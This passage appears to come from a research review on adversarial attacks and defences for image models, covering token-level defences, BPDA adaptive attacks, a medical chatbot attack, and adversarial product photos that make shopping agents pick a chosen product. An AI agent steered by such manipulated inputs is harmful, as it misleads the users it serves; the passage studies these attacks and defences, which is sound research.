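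| Defence | AUC from rebuilt image | AUC from codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.947 | 0.913 |
| None | 0.697 | 0.104 |
| Random noise on the pixels | 0.889 | 0.828 |
| Random noise on the codes, with a vote | 0.719 | 0.105 |
| Encoder trained on attacks | 0.720 | 0.125 |
| Decoder trained on attacks | 0.869 | 0.104 |
| Both trained on attacks | 0.870 | 0.125 |

Training the decoder repairs the reconstructed image but can't help a model that takes the codes as input. Pixel noise helps in both cases on this network, but it made almost no difference on two of the other three.

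When the attacker used BPDA to account for the defence, AUC from rebuilt images fell to about zero for every defence with a retrained encoder or decoder except FSQ, a network that rounds values instead of looking up learned codes. On two of the three datasets, its AUC ranged from 0.014 to 0.781. The vote among noisy codes certified at least 98% of FSQ's answers on two datasets, but only half of those answers were correct, no better than guessing.

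In tests by Loughzali and colleagues, an attack left only 1% of a medical chatbot's answers correct, but random noise of the same size was harmless. These results give little support to their suggestion that ordinary compression or scanner faults could cause the same failures.

### Web pages

AI agents that shop or search read whole screenshots, which contain small text and several pictures. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, an attacker altered one product photo by up to 64/255 to make an agent choose that product. The change was visible, but people could still recognise the products.

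An attacker who knew the defence cut the agent's accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% when the defence was JPEG cleaning, and from 87.5% to 57.5% when it was a four-step diffusion cleaner. With a version of the diffusion cleaner that added more noise outside the areas it identified as important, accuracy fell less, from 89.2% to 80.8%, but this version reduced accuracy on ordinary pages by 5.3 points instead of 3.0.

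The diffusion results are upper bounds on robustness, and probably loose ones. The attack took 60 steps and averaged each gradient over two random cleanings, whereas Du and colleagues used 100 steps and 20 cleanings against DiffPure. The test also favours the cleaner because the diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, which was also the source of the product photos on the simulated pages.

A cleaner built for classifiers can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. Diffusion defences usually shrink their input to 256 × 256 pixels. On photographs with text to read, this lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 points. Cleaning the picture in overlapping tiles at its original size lowered it by only 4.0 points when the agent took the most common answer from 20 cleanings.

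### Do robust models categorise images as people do?

Adversarial training also does not cover pictures that are far from any natural photograph. Reznik and colleagues used generated pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. On these pictures, 17 other robust models agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another.

Unclear pictures do not explain the mismatch between people and classifiers. When people said they were certain, the majority answer of other viewers matched theirs about 93% of the time, but the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched them only about half the time. Those four matched people more often, 65% to 72% of the time, on pictures designed to make other models disagree, so part of the mismatch is specific to the model under attack.

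Among the 17 other models, the more robust ones did not agree with people significantly more often. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training constrains a network's answers near natural images but not its category boundaries elsewhere. The study included no ordinary classifiers, so it does not show that adversarial training makes models less like people. In an earlier test on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which Reznik and colleagues cite, people tended to side with the robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one.
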